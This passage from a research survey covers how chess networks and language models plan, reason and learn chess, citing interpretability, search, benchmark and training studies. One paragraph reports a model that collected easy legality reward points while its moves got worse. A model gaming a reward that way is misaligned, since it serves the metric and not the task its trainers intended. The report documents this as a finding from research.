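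In the middle layers, the square where the player's next move would land, h4 in the example, had an unusually large effect. Patching it in the tenth layer would reduce a probability of 50% to about 13% on average. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role, measured for each puzzle, was less than a third as large on the log-odds scale.

The next step was to find out how this information reaches the first move. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which separately control what each square takes in from the others. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the landing square of the later move back to that of the first. Setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to turn a probability of 50% into at most 18%.

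A probe could also predict the later move itself from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

This is good evidence that T82 represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. The result may not extend to other positions, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require calculation. They also did not test whether the network compares several lines, as an engine's search does.

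*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer and alternative lines. A probe recovered some information from the network about the player's fourth move (the seventh half-move of the line), but with low accuracy. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network considers more than one line, though the effects varied greatly with the kind of position.

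The network may settle on the right move in an earlier layer but play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) connected T82's policy output to earlier layers to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. Its tournament rating was 1082 when stopped after 11 layers, 1670 after 14 and 2268 after all 15. But the full network failed some puzzles that an earlier layer had solved, including a few immediate checkmates.

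Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the look-ahead experiments on them. The effects were similar but somewhat smaller, so the earlier layers probably hadn't found the solutions by luck. In 87% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Adjusting the activations to weaken the late layers' preference for safe play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. That preference is sensible in most games, because most sacrifices are bad.

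In 97% of the same puzzles, the value output gave the player a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. This may help explain why Leela's networks solve more puzzles when they evaluate the position after each legal move than when they play the policy's first choice.

### Adding search to a model that writes text

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) introduced a model closer to an ordinary language model. The Multi-Action-Value model (MAV) has 2.7 billion parameters and the same architecture as Google's Gemini models, but it started from random weights and learned only from game text. It plays chess, Hex, Connect Four and Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order.

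MAV's input specifies the game, a position and the output the model should produce. The model can list the best moves with a winning chance for each, choose one of them, and write out the resulting position. It does without several kinds of outside help that DeepMind's earlier network needed. MAV finds the legal moves itself, scores them in a single response instead of separate runs, and learns to identify Stockfish's preferred move so that it can finish won games.

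The training examples list moves in random order. If the order were alphabetical, a model that skipped a1a4 and wrote a1a5 could not add a1a4 later, and it might also learn to base each score on the ones before it.

In the version with external search, a program runs Monte Carlo tree search and uses MAV for everything that involves chess:

1. MAV lists the legal moves in the current position and scores them.
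2. The program turns the scores into probabilities that favour the best moves but leave every move some chance.
3. It follows a promising line to a position that it has not yet examined.
4. MAV writes out that position, lists its moves and scores them, and the program passes the best score back up the line.
5. After a set number of rounds, the program picks a move.

No chess engine checks the positions during the search. If MAV writes something the program can't parse, the program scores that branch as minus infinity and avoids it. A well-formed but wrong position would pass this check, so the method depends on MAV tracking the board reliably.

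With this search, MAV reached grandmaster strength while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. AlphaZero used about 10,000 simulations, and traditional engines may examine millions of positions. Search made MAV substantially stronger, even though it already scored moves well.

For internal search, Schultz and colleagues removed the outside program and trained the model to write the search as text. They built trees from positions that Stockfish had scored, following two to five candidate moves at each point to a depth of up to three, and wrote each tree out as one sequence. The model learned to produce such a sequence and finish with a move. In one example, MAV without search preferred a move to d6, but after writing out three candidates and the replies to them, the model found the only winning move, a capture on g6. The model played steadily better as its search budget grew.

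The model learned this procedure from program-generated trees that included Stockfish's scores. The result shows that a transformer can carry out a useful search in text, but not that a general-purpose model will invent one when asked to think before moving.

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* describes a model that predicts a stretch of the future along with the next move. A diffusion model fills in a whole sequence over several passes instead of writing from left to right, so the later moves can influence the first. It was 653 points stronger than a model that predicted only the next move and 542 points stronger than one that used Monte Carlo tree search. The second gap is large partly because that particular search was weak, since it relied on separate policy and value models that are difficult to balance.

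### Unfamiliar positions and Chess960

Chess960 makes memorized openings useless without changing how the pieces move, apart from some details of castling. Ruoss and colleagues tested their 9-million-parameter network on it without further training. The network was rated 1539 against bots on Lichess, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. They did not report a Chess960 rating for the larger networks.

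In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a new network of 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's best move, using DeepMind's dataset. They let it choose from all moves, legal or not. Before training, they removed every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both kinds of position can arise when a pawn promotes.

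| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 4 rooks and 15 knights against a bare king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network mostly made legal moves in positions unlike any in its training data. All four of its illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved a pinned piece, an error that general-purpose models also make.

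Its choice of moves worsened much more, though agreement with Stockfish can exaggerate the decline because a starting position usually offers several good moves. In 89% of the Chess960 starts, the network's choice was among Stockfish's top ten. Agreement is a better test on puzzles, which have only one good move. With the rooks and knights, however, the network hardly ever found a strong move.

Whole games gave mixed results. On Lichess, the network's rating was 1550 in ordinary chess with very short time limits and 1571 in Chess960, so the shuffled start seemed to make no difference. In a separate tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish, it finished above levels 0, 1 and 2 in ordinary chess but only above level 0 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people also lose their opening knowledge in Chess960, while Stockfish searches as before.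 They couldn't control who played the network on Lichess, so the two ratings may also reflect different opponents.

Both ratings are far below those of DeepMind's network of the same size. The training target probably accounts for much of the difference, since imitation was also the weakest of DeepMind's three methods. The network had no safeguard against repeating positions, and it drew many of its Lichess games by repetition.

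Horde changes the game more drastically by giving White 36 pawns and no king. Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network still made legal moves 96% of the time but finished last in a tournament with chess engines. It won 76 of 250 games as Black, where capturing as much as possible is a reasonable plan, compared with 31 as White.

Even with many knights on the board, the chess transformer made far fewer illegal moves than the GPT models in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* did in their least familiar positions. The two tests used different positions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The GPT test placed pieces at random and used few pawns, which produced mostly tactical positions. It therefore measured whether the models could apply the rules and calculate. It did not measure how well they plan in quieter positions, where nearly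 any realistic example resembles games they may have seen.

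## What written reasoning adds to play

The chess networks in the previous section choose a move in a single pass. A reasoning model writes text first, often thousands of tokens, and each new token can draw on everything written so far. The model can write down where the pieces are, try a move, work out the opponent's reply, and switch to a different move before it answers.

### From a position to a move

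Bhaskar and colleagues print a full analysis by Queen, their chess-trained language model, which writes its reasoning before it names a move. White is about to play move 13 in a quiet middlegame. The analysis runs as follows:

1. It describes the position. White has pawns on d4 and e3, a bishop on d3 and a knight on c3, and Black hasn't yet developed the bishop on c8.
2. It names three candidate moves: Qc2, e4 and a3.
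3. It follows each candidate through likely replies. After `13. e4 dxe4 14. fxe4 Ng4`, Black's knight attacks White's bishop on f2 and can take it. After `13. Qc2 Bd6 14. Rad1 Be6`, White plays e4 under better conditions.
4. It compares the results and chooses Qc2, with an advantage of about half a pawn.

A model that gets no list of legal moves must also check every move in these lines against the rules, including the opponent's.

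The printed analysis contains mistakes. It says Black's knight on f8 is still on its starting square, but knights start on b8 and g8. It also credits Black with having both bishops, although White has both too. Neither mistake affects the choice of Qc2, perhaps because Queen also receives the position through a Leela network and doesn't depend on its own description. A general-purpose model has no second source, so a misread square is more likely to lead to a bad move.

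Kolasani and colleagues give two examples of this, both illegal moves. In the position `1k3b2/1p2pp1r/p7/3p4/3r4/8/PKb5/8`, White has only a king and a pawn, and the king is attacking Black's bishop on c2. The model, playing Black, tried `d5e4`, a pawn capture on an empty square. Moving the bishop there, `c2e4`, would have been legal and safe. In the other position, the model tried to move White's knight on b6.

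Models fail even more often at the last step, delivering the answer. Of the errors that Kolasani and colleagues counted across 76 models, most of them without reasoning, 62% were replies without a recognisable command and 38% were illegal moves. Sound analysis can also end in the wrong move, as Wen and colleagues found with GPT-5.

### A random opponent

Kolasani and colleagues designed their test to measure chess skill and instruction-following together. The model could request the board and the legal moves but received no record of earlier moves. It lost if it gave three unusable replies at one step or went through ten exchanges without moving. A game that reached 100 moves by each side was a draw.

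Each model first played 30 games as Black against a program that picked legal moves at random. The table gives the average results for the models that scored anything.

| Result | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drawn | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost through instruction errors | 24.4% | 71.9% |

The random mover hardly ever won through its own play. Models without reasoning usually lost because they broke the protocol, and those that followed it rarely won. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, made legal moves up to the 100-turn limit in 87% of 71 games without checkmating an opponent that gives pieces away.

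Reasoning models also had trouble finishing games. Of the 74 games o4-mini played at low effort, 45% ended in checkmate and 18% in stalemate, a draw in which the player to move has no legal move but isn't in check. Presumably the model had trapped the random mover's king without attacking it. Only o3 at medium effort won all its games.

The averages overstate the performance of both groups because they leave out 35 models that lost every game through instruction errors. Some of these were reasoning models, including QwQ-32B, which never completed a game despite writing 8,158 tokens per move, more than any other model with a recorded count.

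Reasoning models also chose better moves. GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't reason in writing, blundered on 31.3% of its moves and played Stockfish's first choice on 4.1%. For o4-mini at medium effort, the figures were 4.2% and 19.5%.

### An engine as opponent

The best reasoning models then played Komodo Dragon, again as Black. At low effort, o3 had the highest rating, 758 on the Chess.com scale, and was the only model above the site's average of 611. The table compares its actual scores with those the Elo formula predicts for a player rated 758 who always plays Black, a disadvantage of about 35 points.

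| Dragon level | Dragon's rating | o3 (low), actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 81.8% | 94% |
| 2 | 375 | 72.7% | 88% |
| 3 | 500 | 75.8% | 78% |
| 4 | 625 | 68.2% | 64% |
| 5 | 750 | 71.9% | 46% |
| 10 | 1375 | 3.0% | 2% |

The rating of 758 is therefore a compromise: the model lost more points to the weakest opponents, and fewer to level 5, than the formula predicts for that rating. Timeouts may explain part of this. OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes failed to answer within ten minutes, and Kolasani and colleagues counted these games as losses when the opponent was Dragon. The model would have lost points this way against every opponent, however weak.

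Timeouts can't fully explain this pattern, because Grok 3 Mini rarely timed out and showed it too. At high effort it scored 51.5% against level 1 and 25.0% against level 5, whereas a single rating would predict a fall from about 73% to 13%. Dragon's lower levels may be closer in strength than their official ratings suggest. With about 33 games per level, chance also accounts for some of the unevenness.

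### More tokens per move

Testers can use a reasoning model's effort setting to vary the amount of written reasoning without changing the model. Higher effort consistently improved play. The token and cost figures are averages over all the games that Kolasani and colleagues tracked.

| Model and effort | Tokens per move | Cost per game | Score against random mover | Score against Dragon level 1 |
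|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (low) | 670 | $0.48 | 36.7% | 10.6% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 2,338 | $1.61 | 67.0% | 39.5% |
| o4-mini (low) | 680 | $0.53 | 70.9% | 30.3% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 2,156 | $1.11 | 84.3% | 53.8% |
| o4-mini (high) | 5,695 | $2.71 | 96.1% | 61.1% |

Between low and high effort, o4-mini's score against Dragon rose by the equivalent of about 220 Elo points, while its token use increased more than eightfold. That is roughly 70 points for each doubling of tokens. The estimate is rough because it is based on 33 games at low effort and 27 at high.

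Running several copies of a model in parallel helped much less. Kolasani and colleagues had three copies of o4-mini at low effort each propose a reply, and another copy at medium effort combine the proposals. This setup did slightly better than a single copy at medium effort, but with five proposers it did slightly worse.

Combining different models helped more. On its own, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 32.3% against the random mover, largely because of instruction errors. When a non-reasoning GPT-4.1 model received DeepSeek-R1's proposals and two from GPT-4.1 mini, the score rose to 62.9% and no game ended early. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 78.9%. Both models could evidently play better chess than their solo scores suggested, but they often failed to give a move in the required form.

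### Changing the board, the legal moves and the history

In further experiments, Kolasani and colleagues varied the input to two models, keeping both at low effort. Each score comes from 30 games against an opponent that plays random moves, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

| Setting | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7% | 83.3% |
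| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Both in the prompt, moving the only action | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board drawn with letters | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| Board as FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board as FEN, no legal moves available | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Earlier moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Model plays White | 78.3% | 83.3% |

Replacing the standard diagram of chess symbols with a FEN string added 22 points for o4-mini, almost as much as raising its reasoning effort from low to high. The format made almost no difference for Grok 3 Mini. Both models improved when they no longer had to request information, which suggests that part of the difficulty in the standard test comes from managing the conversation.

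Removing the list of legal moves lowered o4-mini's result by 8 points and Grok 3 Mini's by 27, compared with the other test that supplied a FEN. This is the right comparison because the version without the list also supplied a FEN, since the standard diagram doesn't show castling rights. The paper's main text describes o4-mini as improving without the list, but that apparent rise, from 73.3% to 86.7%, is relative to the standard test, which had no FEN. Written reasoning let o4-mini work out most legal moves for itself, while Grok 3 Mini depended heavily on the list.

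Adding the earlier moves to the prompt reduced o4-mini's blunders from 11.2% to 1.6% of its moves, but its score rose by only three points. A random opponent seldom punishes a blunder, so avoiding one wins few extra games. Grok 3 Mini's blunders fell from 9.1% to 3.5%, and its score rose by 13 points.

### How far 2026 models have moved

The rating of 758 for o3 (low) was surpassed within months. According to Doroshenko, GPT-5.5 at medium effort led the test's public leaderboard in May 2026 with a rating of 1532, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1511. GPT-5.5's lead of 774 points over o3 (low) implies an expected score of about 99% against it. This comparison is approximate because the *LLM Chess Leaderboard* computes ratings from games against both Dragon and the random mover.

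In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues published ratings for three frontier models, all at high reasoning effort. Each model played 32 games, four against each of eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865. Half the games began with `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6` and half with `1. d4 d5 2. c4 e6`, and each model played both colours.

The prompt contained the FENs of the current and earlier positions and the side to move, but no list of legal moves. Its instructions were to write a detailed analysis, then give the best move, the main line, a few other promising moves and a numerical evaluation. The paper doesn't say whether an illegal move lost the game or led to a retry, which could affect the ratings.

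The same study tested the models on 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions from human games. A first move passed if it lowered the winning chance by less than 10 percentage points compared with Stockfish's choice. A whole line passed if every move in it, by either side, met the same standard.

| Model | Rating | Puzzles: first move | Puzzles: whole line | Ordinary positions: first move | Ordinary positions: whole line |
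|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 73.6% | 47.1% |

These ratings are on the Lichess scale, so subtracting 758 from them would not give the true gain. The two best models rank above most club players and well below the median FIDE master, who is rated 2470. It is less certain which of the two is stronger. By the Elo formula, a rating of 2201 corresponds to about 10 points from these 32 games and 2071 to about 7.5, and each rating could easily be off by 150 or more. The two models also performed almost equally well on the puzzles.

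The scores for whole lines show that the reasoning becomes less reliable further ahead. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose a good first move, about one in five of its lines in puzzles and nearly three in ten in ordinary positions still contained a later mistake. A good first move therefore doesn't mean that the model foresaw what would follow.

Epoch AI's puzzles are stricter, because only the best move counts. A program creates them by playing six random moves for each side and continuing the game with a weakened Stockfish. It then finds positions where the weakened Stockfish missed the only good move, and discards most of those that a simple capture would solve. Models may write up to a million tokens per puzzle.

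When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, the best frontier model solved less than 40%. Doroshenko reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64% by July 2026, the highest of 55 results. Both figures come from the first version. In October Epoch AI released a second version and retested the models, with broadly similar results.

Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles without a time limit. The two best, with US Chess Federation ratings of 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, and the others solved between 40% and 50%. Their sample was somewhat harder than the full set, with AI scores averaging 5.4 points lower on it. GPT-5.6 Sol's 64% on the full set therefore probably corresponds to a little under 60% on their sample, which would put it between the two groups. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both available by July 2026, and newer models may well do better.

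### What a game costs

In 2025, Kolasani and colleagues recorded average costs per game of $0.32 for GPT-4o, $8.17 for o3 at low effort and $22.56 for o1-preview. The lowest averages are partly due to failure, since a game costs little when the model breaks the protocol early.

Strong play was still expensive in 2026. Bhaskar and colleagues report that a game with GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort often cost more than $15, which is why they didn't play more of them. At $15, a 40-move game costs about 38 cents per move.

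GPT-5.6 Sol was far cheaper at low effort than at high effort, but apparently much weaker. To produce training examples for Queen, Bhaskar and colleagues paid $652 for 15,000 of its low-effort analyses, or about 4 cents each. They kept the 8,602 (57%) whose recommended move was legal and not a serious mistake. At high effort, the model's first move met that standard in more than 80% of positions in both tests. The positions and Stockfish settings differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the extra reasoning adds.

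### Possible reasons for the gain

The most direct evidence is for additional computation per move, because raising the reasoning effort improves play without changing the model. This also fits Schultz and colleagues' finding that their chess-trained model played better when it wrote out a larger search. But the number of tokens alone explains little. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 4,600 tokens per move and won 23% of its games against the random mover, while o3 at low effort wrote about 1,900 and won 90%.

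Part of the benefit may come from explicit checks of the board. A model that writes down where each piece stands can look the information up later instead of working it out again from the FEN. The success of o4-mini without a list of legal moves fits this explanation, as does Wen and colleagues' finding that a ready-made list of pieces helps. However, none of these experiments removed the board checks while keeping the rest of the reasoning, so they don't show how much the checks contribute. Slatton's attempt with GPT-4 in 2023 also failed, which shows that asking for written steps isn't enough by itself.

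Better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, probably matters too. Doroshenko reported that on the AI Chess Leaderboard, the best score for continuing a game was close to the best score for reasoning in writing. If the two scores are at all comparable, newer models can find good moves without working through them in writing first. Stronger first guesses would also make written reasoning more effective, since the model would use its tokens on better candidate moves. Differences between models at the same effort setting also suggest that pretraining matters, though they could come from later training. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's first move passed in 82% of the puzzles and GPT-5.6 Luna's in 54%.

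Reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for solving them. Chess would suit this method, since an engine can grade any move automatically. The tests described here can't show whether developers included chess in this training. Newly generated puzzles like Epoch AI's rule out memorized answers, but a model could still have practised on thousands of similar positions.

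Training on other subjects might be enough to improve a model's chess. Kolasani and colleagues compared models' chess ratings with their scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, and found a correlation of 0.69, as one would expect if a general improvement in reasoning carried over to chess. The evidence is weak because the comparison covers only about seven models, all reasoning models, and a correlation that size could arise by chance (p = 0.089).

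## Training general language models to play chess

Developers disclose little about how much chess data they use to train frontier models. Researchers have therefore trained smaller open models on chess, which lets them control the data and measure its effect. Some continue the model's ordinary training on game records, some reward it for solving puzzles, and some connect it to a network that already plays chess well.

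### Fine-tuning on game records

Fine-tuning a language model on games works like its original training, except that the text consists of game records. In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on 2.8 million PGN games, mostly between players rated above 2000.

The model trained by Noever and colleagues wrote complete game records, including ratings for both players. The Elo of 2,637 mentioned in their paper describes the ratings in 971 of those records, not how well the model played. About 10% of the model's moves were illegal, and a filter removed them when people played against it. One printed game follows a well-known line of the Sicilian Defence for eight moves, then has a white rook capture on e6, a square that neither white rook can reach. The paper also reports that the model played openings well and later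 stages worse.

Much smaller models can learn to make legal moves. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125M, which has about a sixth as many parameters, on a million examples. The model's moves were almost always legal in 10,000 test cases.

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ChessGPT*, trained a language model on both chess games and writing about chess, so that it could learn people's reasons as well as their moves. Their model is unrelated to the small chess-only transformer of the same name. They started from RedPajama-3B, an open language model, and collected 17.5 million Lichess games, 3.2 million puzzles, about 8,000 books, 140,000 forum posts and 245,000 games with written commentary. Training raised the model's score from 23.2% to 99.5% on a test of tracking the position through short games.

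Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known rating for a fine-tuned model, 1788 for ChessLLM, in *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on positions in FEN, each paired with the best move. Training on long games instead of short ones raised the rating by 350 points. The trained model played weakened versions of Stockfish and had up to ten attempts at each move.

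Ethan Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, recalculated the rating from the same results and got 1530. The difference comes from the method. Zhang and colleagues updated the rating after every game:

`new rating = old rating + K × (score − expected score)`

The final Elo rating depends on the starting rating and on K, which Zhang and colleagues didn't disclose. Ethan Tang instead looked for the rating at which the Elo formula predicts the points the model scored. Having ten attempts at a legal move also helped the model. According to Tang, 99.1% of ChessLLM's moves were legal on the first attempt. At that rate, about 30% of 40-move games would still include an illegal first attempt. Nobody else can repeat the test, because Zhang and colleagues released neither the model nor its data.

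This kind of training may also damage the model's other abilities. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* that a model trained mostly on FEN strings may start to answer ordinary questions in fragments of chess notation.

Written explanations can also serve as training data. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 on a million positions with notes on strategy and tactics. The model then outperformed GPT, Claude and Gemini models at picking the better of two moves. This task is much easier than playing, because a random guess is right half the time and both moves are legal.

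### Reinforcement learning and its plateau

Most of the chess experiments with reinforcement learning use a method called GRPO, in which the model analyses the same position several times and names a move each time. Each answer i gets a reward r, and training compares it with the rest of the group:

`advantage_i = (r_i − mean of r) / standard deviation of r`

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model answers a puzzle eight times, and only one answer is correct and earns a reward of 1. That answer has an advantage of about 2.6, and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the puzzle, so the method needs a model that sometimes succeeds.

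Hwang and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama 3.1 model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt gave the position in FEN notation and the legal moves in SAN. One reward was 1 for the correct move and 0 for any other. The other was the winning chance that DeepMind's 270-million-parameter chess network assigned to the move, so a reasonable second choice received nearly as much reward as the best move.

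With the all-or-nothing reward, the smaller Qwen model and Llama learned nothing useful. The graded reward worked better than both the all-or-nothing reward and fine-tuning on the correct moves. But every model levelled off at 25% to 30% of the test puzzles solved, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had solved 66.5% of puzzles from the same collection.

To test whether the models lacked good examples of reasoning, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned two of them on 1,000 analyses by o3 before reinforcement learning. The models then wrote fuller analyses but reached about the same plateau, and Llama did worse than before.

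The cause therefore seemed to be weak knowledge of chess. Before the chess training, none of the models ever gave the correct FEN after one to five moves. The instruction-trained versions chose the better of two moves 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the prompt didn't list the legal moves, reinforcement learning brought no improvement. Hwang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can strengthen knowledge from pretraining but can't replace it. GPT-4 had a better start because its pretraining included games by players rated 1800 or higher, according to the OpenAI paper that Willison quotes.

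One printed answer illustrates how little the trained models understood. In the position `6k1/1r3p2/4p1p1/3pQ2p/3r3P/8/5PP1/6K1`, White has a queen, a king and three pawns, and can capture an undefended rook on d4. The larger Qwen model described White as having two queens and a rook. It then chose Qxd5 as the most threatening move, although that move loses the queen for a pawn.

The models may have learned even less than the plateau suggests. They scored much lower when moves were written in UCI notation than in SAN, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to the amount of SAN in pretraining text. But a list of legal moves in SAN also contains hints. In another example, the list included `Qg7#`, where "#" marks checkmate. The smaller Qwen model chose this move after a muddled analysis that called it a "possible capture method", although it captures nothing.

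Each run also lasted only 150 training steps, about one pass through 19,200 positions, so longer training might have helped.

### Rebuilding the whole pipeline in chess

If missing chess knowledge caused the plateau, a model with more chess pretraining should gain more from reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with models that learned nothing but chess. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and went through three stages:

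1. In pretraining they predicted the moves of human games from Lichess.
2. In fine-tuning they learned to write out several possible continuations of a puzzle, followed by the solution. The continuations came from a pretrained model, and a program arranged them as a tree.
3. In reinforcement learning they solved puzzles for a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

The models wrote only moves, with no words. This makes the results easier to interpret, but less directly applicable to a general-purpose model.

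The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the more puzzles it solved after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Over the range tested, the score rose roughly as follows:

`score = starting score + B × log10(compute / starting compute)`

Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a fixed number of points, and that number was larger for models with more pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of the training budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5% of a small budget to 32% of a large one. These results support Hwang and colleagues' explanation, and a language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

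Shen and colleagues also examined whether reinforcement learning teaches new moves or only makes the model choose known ones more often. They compared the share of puzzles solved in one attempt with the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. A model that solves a puzzle one time in five has a 20% chance of solving it in one attempt, but about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 16. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the one-attempt score, while the 16-attempt score stayed nearly flat for the larger models. Most of the gain therefore came from models solving more reliably the puzzles that they could already solve sometimes. On hard puzzles, however, training sometimes made the model more likely to play correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, though it also made some wrong moves more likely.

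### More legal moves, but no better ones

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, found that reinforcement learning can remove errors without improving the choice of moves. Kshirsagar first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 12,002 positions with written explanations. One version of the model then continued to reason in words, while another reasoned without words by feeding its last internal activation back in as the next input at each step.

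| Training | Legal moves | False claims of checkmate in 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on explanations | 38% | 28 |
| Written reasoning, after reinforcement learning | 52% | 0 |
| Silent reasoning, before reinforcement learning | 48% | 19 |
| Silent reasoning, after reinforcement learning | 61% | 0 |

The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice stayed flat throughout the silent training.

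Kshirsagar's first reward added points for legality to points for move quality, and the model earned the easy legality points while its moves got worse. In the final reward, an illegal move or a false claim of checkmate scored −1, and correctly identifying a checkmate scored +1. Any other legal move scored `exp(−centipawns lost / 120)`, which gives 1 for the best move, 0.37 for a loss of 120 centipawns and 0.08 for a loss of 300.

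Kshirsagar then tested whether the model used its silent steps as a scratchpad. Replacing the activations in those steps with random noise, or with the same fixed vector at every position, did not change how well it played. Removing the steps made it play slightly worse. Only replacing the activations with zeros did serious harm, reducing the share of legal moves to 1% in the model before reinforcement learning and 9% after it. Because the content of the silent steps apparently didn't matter, Kshirsagar concludes that training had stored the improvement in the network's weights.

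This doesn't show that written analysis is also unnecessary, because the interventions covered only silent steps. The model was also still poor at making legal moves. It did so 61% of the time, far less often than OPT-125M, which had less than a hundredth of the parameters but roughly 80 times as many training examples.

### Putting an engine's solution into words

Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, got past the early stages of this problem with better examples of reasoning. An engine knows the right move but can't explain it, while a language model can write an explanation but often picks the wrong move. They combined the two:

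1. Stockfish computed the best line for a Lichess puzzle.
2. Gemini 3 Flash received that line, the puzzle's theme and its difficulty. The prompt told it to write a short analysis that reached the solution as if it didn't know the answer.
3. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned to produce such analyses without seeing the hints.
4. Reinforcement learning on new puzzles rewarded it for the correct first move.

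The prompts for the small model listed the pieces, their squares and the legal moves. The puzzles covered 50 of the rarer themes about equally.

The model's accuracy on chess puzzles rose from nearly zero to 40.9% after fine-tuning and to 48.1% after reinforcement learning. The final model, C1-4B, outperformed Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 40.8% without Stockfish's help. GPT-5 scored 76.7% but wrote an average of about 12,200 tokens per puzzle, compared with 178 for C1-4B.

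Much of the gain came from using more data. Fine-tuning on 8,000 examples gave an accuracy of about 20%, compared with 40.9% for 39,000. The pretence of not knowing the answer also helped. Without it, accuracy with 8,000 examples was 16.3%. Doubling the model's size added just 1.3 points. These results suggest that Hwang and colleagues' 1,000 analyses by o3 may have been too few.

Reinforcement learning helped most on easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 51% to 65%. On the hardest puzzles, it fell from 26% to 22%, a difference of four puzzles that could be due to chance. Tang and colleagues suspect that the written explanations of hard puzzles often miss the real reason for the move. Rewarding only the final answer would not correct those explanations.

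C1-4B's ability to solve puzzles did not carry over to whole games. When Bhaskar and colleagues tested it against eight engines, it lost all 32 games. In ordinary positions from human games, only 38.8% of its moves avoided a mistake, compared with 73.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest frontier model they tested. C1-4B had trained only on positions where a winning tactic exists, which did little to teach it how to play when there isn't one.

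### What puzzle scores measure

Ethan Tang built a simple model, KinGPT, to find out how much chess ability a good puzzle score requires. It has 25 million parameters, reads one character at a time, and learned only from positions paired with their best moves. It can only name a move, not explain it. Yet it solved 70.3% of puzzles across the 20 themes on which C1-4B had scored 53.6%. The two scores come from different samples of puzzles, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

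The source of the training data made a large difference. The table gives results on 600 positions from puzzles that end in checkmate within three moves.

| KinGPT's training data | Best moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3 million puzzle positions | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| 54,681 positions from Stockfish games | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| Both | 84.6% | 99.5% |

Ethan Tang takes this as a sign that training on ordinary games doesn't easily produce skill at puzzles. But the puzzle set was also 244 times as large, so the comparison doesn't show whether the kind of data or the amount made the difference.

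The next test used the same positions but presented the question differently. Some prompts included the number of moves needed for checkmate. In other runs, the model had ten attempts, either without feedback or with a program that rejected bad moves and listed the remaining legal ones.

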